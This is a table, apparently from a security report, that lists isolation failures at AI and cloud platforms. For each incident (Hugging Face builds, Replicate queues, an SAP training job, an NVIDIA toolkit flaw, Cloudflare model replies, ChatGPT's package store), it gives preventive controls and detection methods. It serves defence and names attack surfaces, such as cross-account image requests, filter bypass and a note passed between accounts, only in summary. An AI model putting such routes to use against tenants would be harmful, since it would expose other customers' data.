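| Application build at Hugging Face, 2024 | Registry logins restricted to one customer's images | Signature checks before an image runs, against tampering | A test build that requests another account's image |
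| Shared queue at Replicate, 2024 | Queue logins restricted to one customer's requests | Encrypting each customer's requests with a separate key | Logs of changed requests |
| Training job at SAP, 2024 | Refusing the job settings that bypassed the traffic filter | Logins on internal services | Logs of one job contacting many services |
| NVIDIA toolkit flaw at Replicate and DigitalOcean | A virtual machine for each customer, with the toolkit inside | Keeping shared credentials off the host | Logs of a customer's machine using those credentials |
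| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No single control for the whole attack | Blocking the metadata service and using separate credentials for each cluster | Security alerts, which staff connected too late |
| CosmosEscape | Keys that each open one account | A separate, isolated query engine for each customer | Access logs |
| Other customers' text in Cloudflare's model replies | Clearing cache memory between requests | Separate model servers for groups of customers | Marker records and tests with very long prompts |
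| Leftover data on Cloudflare's disks | Wiping disk space, or a separate key for each container's disk | Keeping passwords out of files | A test that reads newly assigned disk space |
| Messages in ChatGPT's package store | Read-only access to the store | Giving ChatGPT access to less of the user's email | A test that passes a note between two accounts |
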